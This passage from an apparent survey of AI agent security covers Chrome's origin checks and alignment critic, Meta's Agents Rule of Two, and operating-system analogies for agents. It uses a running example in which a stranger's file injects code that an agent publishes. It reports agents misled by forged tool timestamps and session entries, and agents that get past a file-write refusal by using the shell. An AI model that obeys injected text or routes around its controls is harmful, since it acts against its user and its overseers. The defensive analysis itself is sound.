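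When the agent tries to visit a new origin, a separate model checks whether the origin is relevant to Alice's task. This model doesn't receive web content, so a hostile page can't give it instructions directly. Another isolated model, which Google calls the User Alignment Critic, reviews a description of each proposed action and can veto the action. The design borrows from CaMeL but drops its fixed plan. Chrome's main model still reads untrusted pages and decides what to do next, which lets it adapt but also leaves it open to prompt injection.

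The limits therefore confine a fooled agent to the sites relevant to the task. It could still order forty kilograms of flour. To catch that, Chrome relies on the critic and on asking Alice before a purchase. Parker also says the first version tracked only the second list, to avoid blocking too much while Google learned how people used the agent. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) still describes the restriction to relevant origins as a central protection, but neither account gives figures for how many attacks it stops or how many legitimate tasks it interrupts.

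### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a test they can apply before they build anything. It adapts Chromium's Rule of 2 from code to agents. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
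- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't work without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

Alice's agent has all three, because it reads the stranger's file, holds her key and publishes code. She could remove the first by letting it read only files from colleagues. Meta suggests a similar limit for an internal coding agent that works on important systems, with a filter that checks who wrote each piece of data. She could remove the second by having an agent without the key write the fix, or the third by publishing the result herself. With either of the last two changes, the stranger's lines still reach her, and she is protected only if she notices them.

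Meta acknowledges that a design can follow the rule and still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it, which is a real danger given Anthropic's findings on approval fatigue. The rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions either. Some useful agents don't fit it, such as those that run in the background with nobody available to approve anything. Meta gives no measurements of how much the rule reduces harm. It is probably most useful for identifying dangerous combinations early, when a developer can still split an agent in two.

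### Is an agent like an operating system?

Pirch and colleagues conclude that well-known operating system techniques can fix many, but not all, of the weaknesses they found. They think developers could make agents safer just by combining protections that different products already have. Their results support this for sandboxes, and to some extent for network filters, since NemoClaw's filter was the only one that stopped the agent from fetching any address the attacker named. The support is weaker for attacks between users and between skills. No agent in the study properly isolated users or skills from one another, so the effect of such isolation on those attacks, and on the agent's usefulness, is a prediction.

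Li and colleagues go further and argue that an agent already is an operating system. It divides the computer's resources among several activities, controls access to them through a fixed set of tools, and keeps information from one session to the next. Operating systems developed protections for these functions over five decades, while agents acquired the functions in about three years. Li and colleagues looked in today's agents for 116 mechanisms from operating system textbooks. They found 11 in essentially the same form and no counterpart for 65, most of which are protections.

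Working from a textbook list reveals gaps that cataloguing known attacks would miss, such as the lack of a trusted clock. An agent may have to decide whether a certificate has expired or a ban on new releases has ended, and it gets the time from text. In experiments on Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, a false date in a note changed no decision in 30 runs because the agents checked the system clock, but a false time returned by a tool misled them in all 15 runs. All three agents also accepted a forged entry in a saved session as a message from the user.

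The count of 65 missing mechanisms is a rough measure of risk. It gives a missing memory limit the same weight as a missing privilege boundary, and 84 of the 116 verdicts rest on the researchers' own analysis of documentation and design. Their experiments tested 25 mechanisms with one model and changed two of the verdicts. The experiments checked whether each protection existed but didn't measure how often attackers could exploit its absence. The paper's title also slightly overstates the danger by referring to Ring 0, the processor mode in which the kernel runs, because an agent with Alice's rights still can't read Bob's private files.

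In practice the two groups agree on most things. Both want software outside the model to enforce the rules. Li and colleagues show that instructions in a prompt can't do this, because injected text can override them and nobody can verify that the model will obey. They add that the outside software has to check every route to an action, since the agents they tested would refuse to write a file through one tool and then write it through the shell.

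Pirch and colleagues compare the model to a user, so the natural response is to limit its account. Li and colleagues compare it to the processor, a comparison that directs attention to the authority behind each piece of text the model acts on. The second comparison fits Alice's case better, because her request and the stranger's file direct the agent with equal authority, and limiting the agent's account wouldn't separate them. However, operating systems can give programs different privileges because the processor enforces the difference, but a model doesn't enforce such a difference between pieces of text. CaMeL comes closest to enforcing it from outside the model, but the agent then completes fewer tasks, as described above.

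Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, object to giving agents the stable set of permissions that operating systems usually give a user or service, because an agent may fix code in the morning and book a flight in the afternoon. They propose permissions that apply to a named tool, limit the values it accepts, expire after a set time and can be withdrawn. The paper presents a design but no measurements.

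Older systems changed permissions as work progressed. OpenSSH's monitor accepted different requests at each stage of a login, but its developers knew the stages in advance. An agent's permissions would have to depend on what Alice asks for. If she sets them herself for every task, she will soon approve them without reading them. If a model sets them, it has to do so without access to the stranger's text, as Chrome's model does, and it can still misjudge what the task requires.

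Limiting the agent's permissions to a single task would give the stranger much less to exploit. Alice's agent could have permission to publish one new version of one project within the next hour, with no access to her other projects or her employer's other servers. But the agent needs that permission to do the task she set, so the stranger's extra lines would still be published with the new version.
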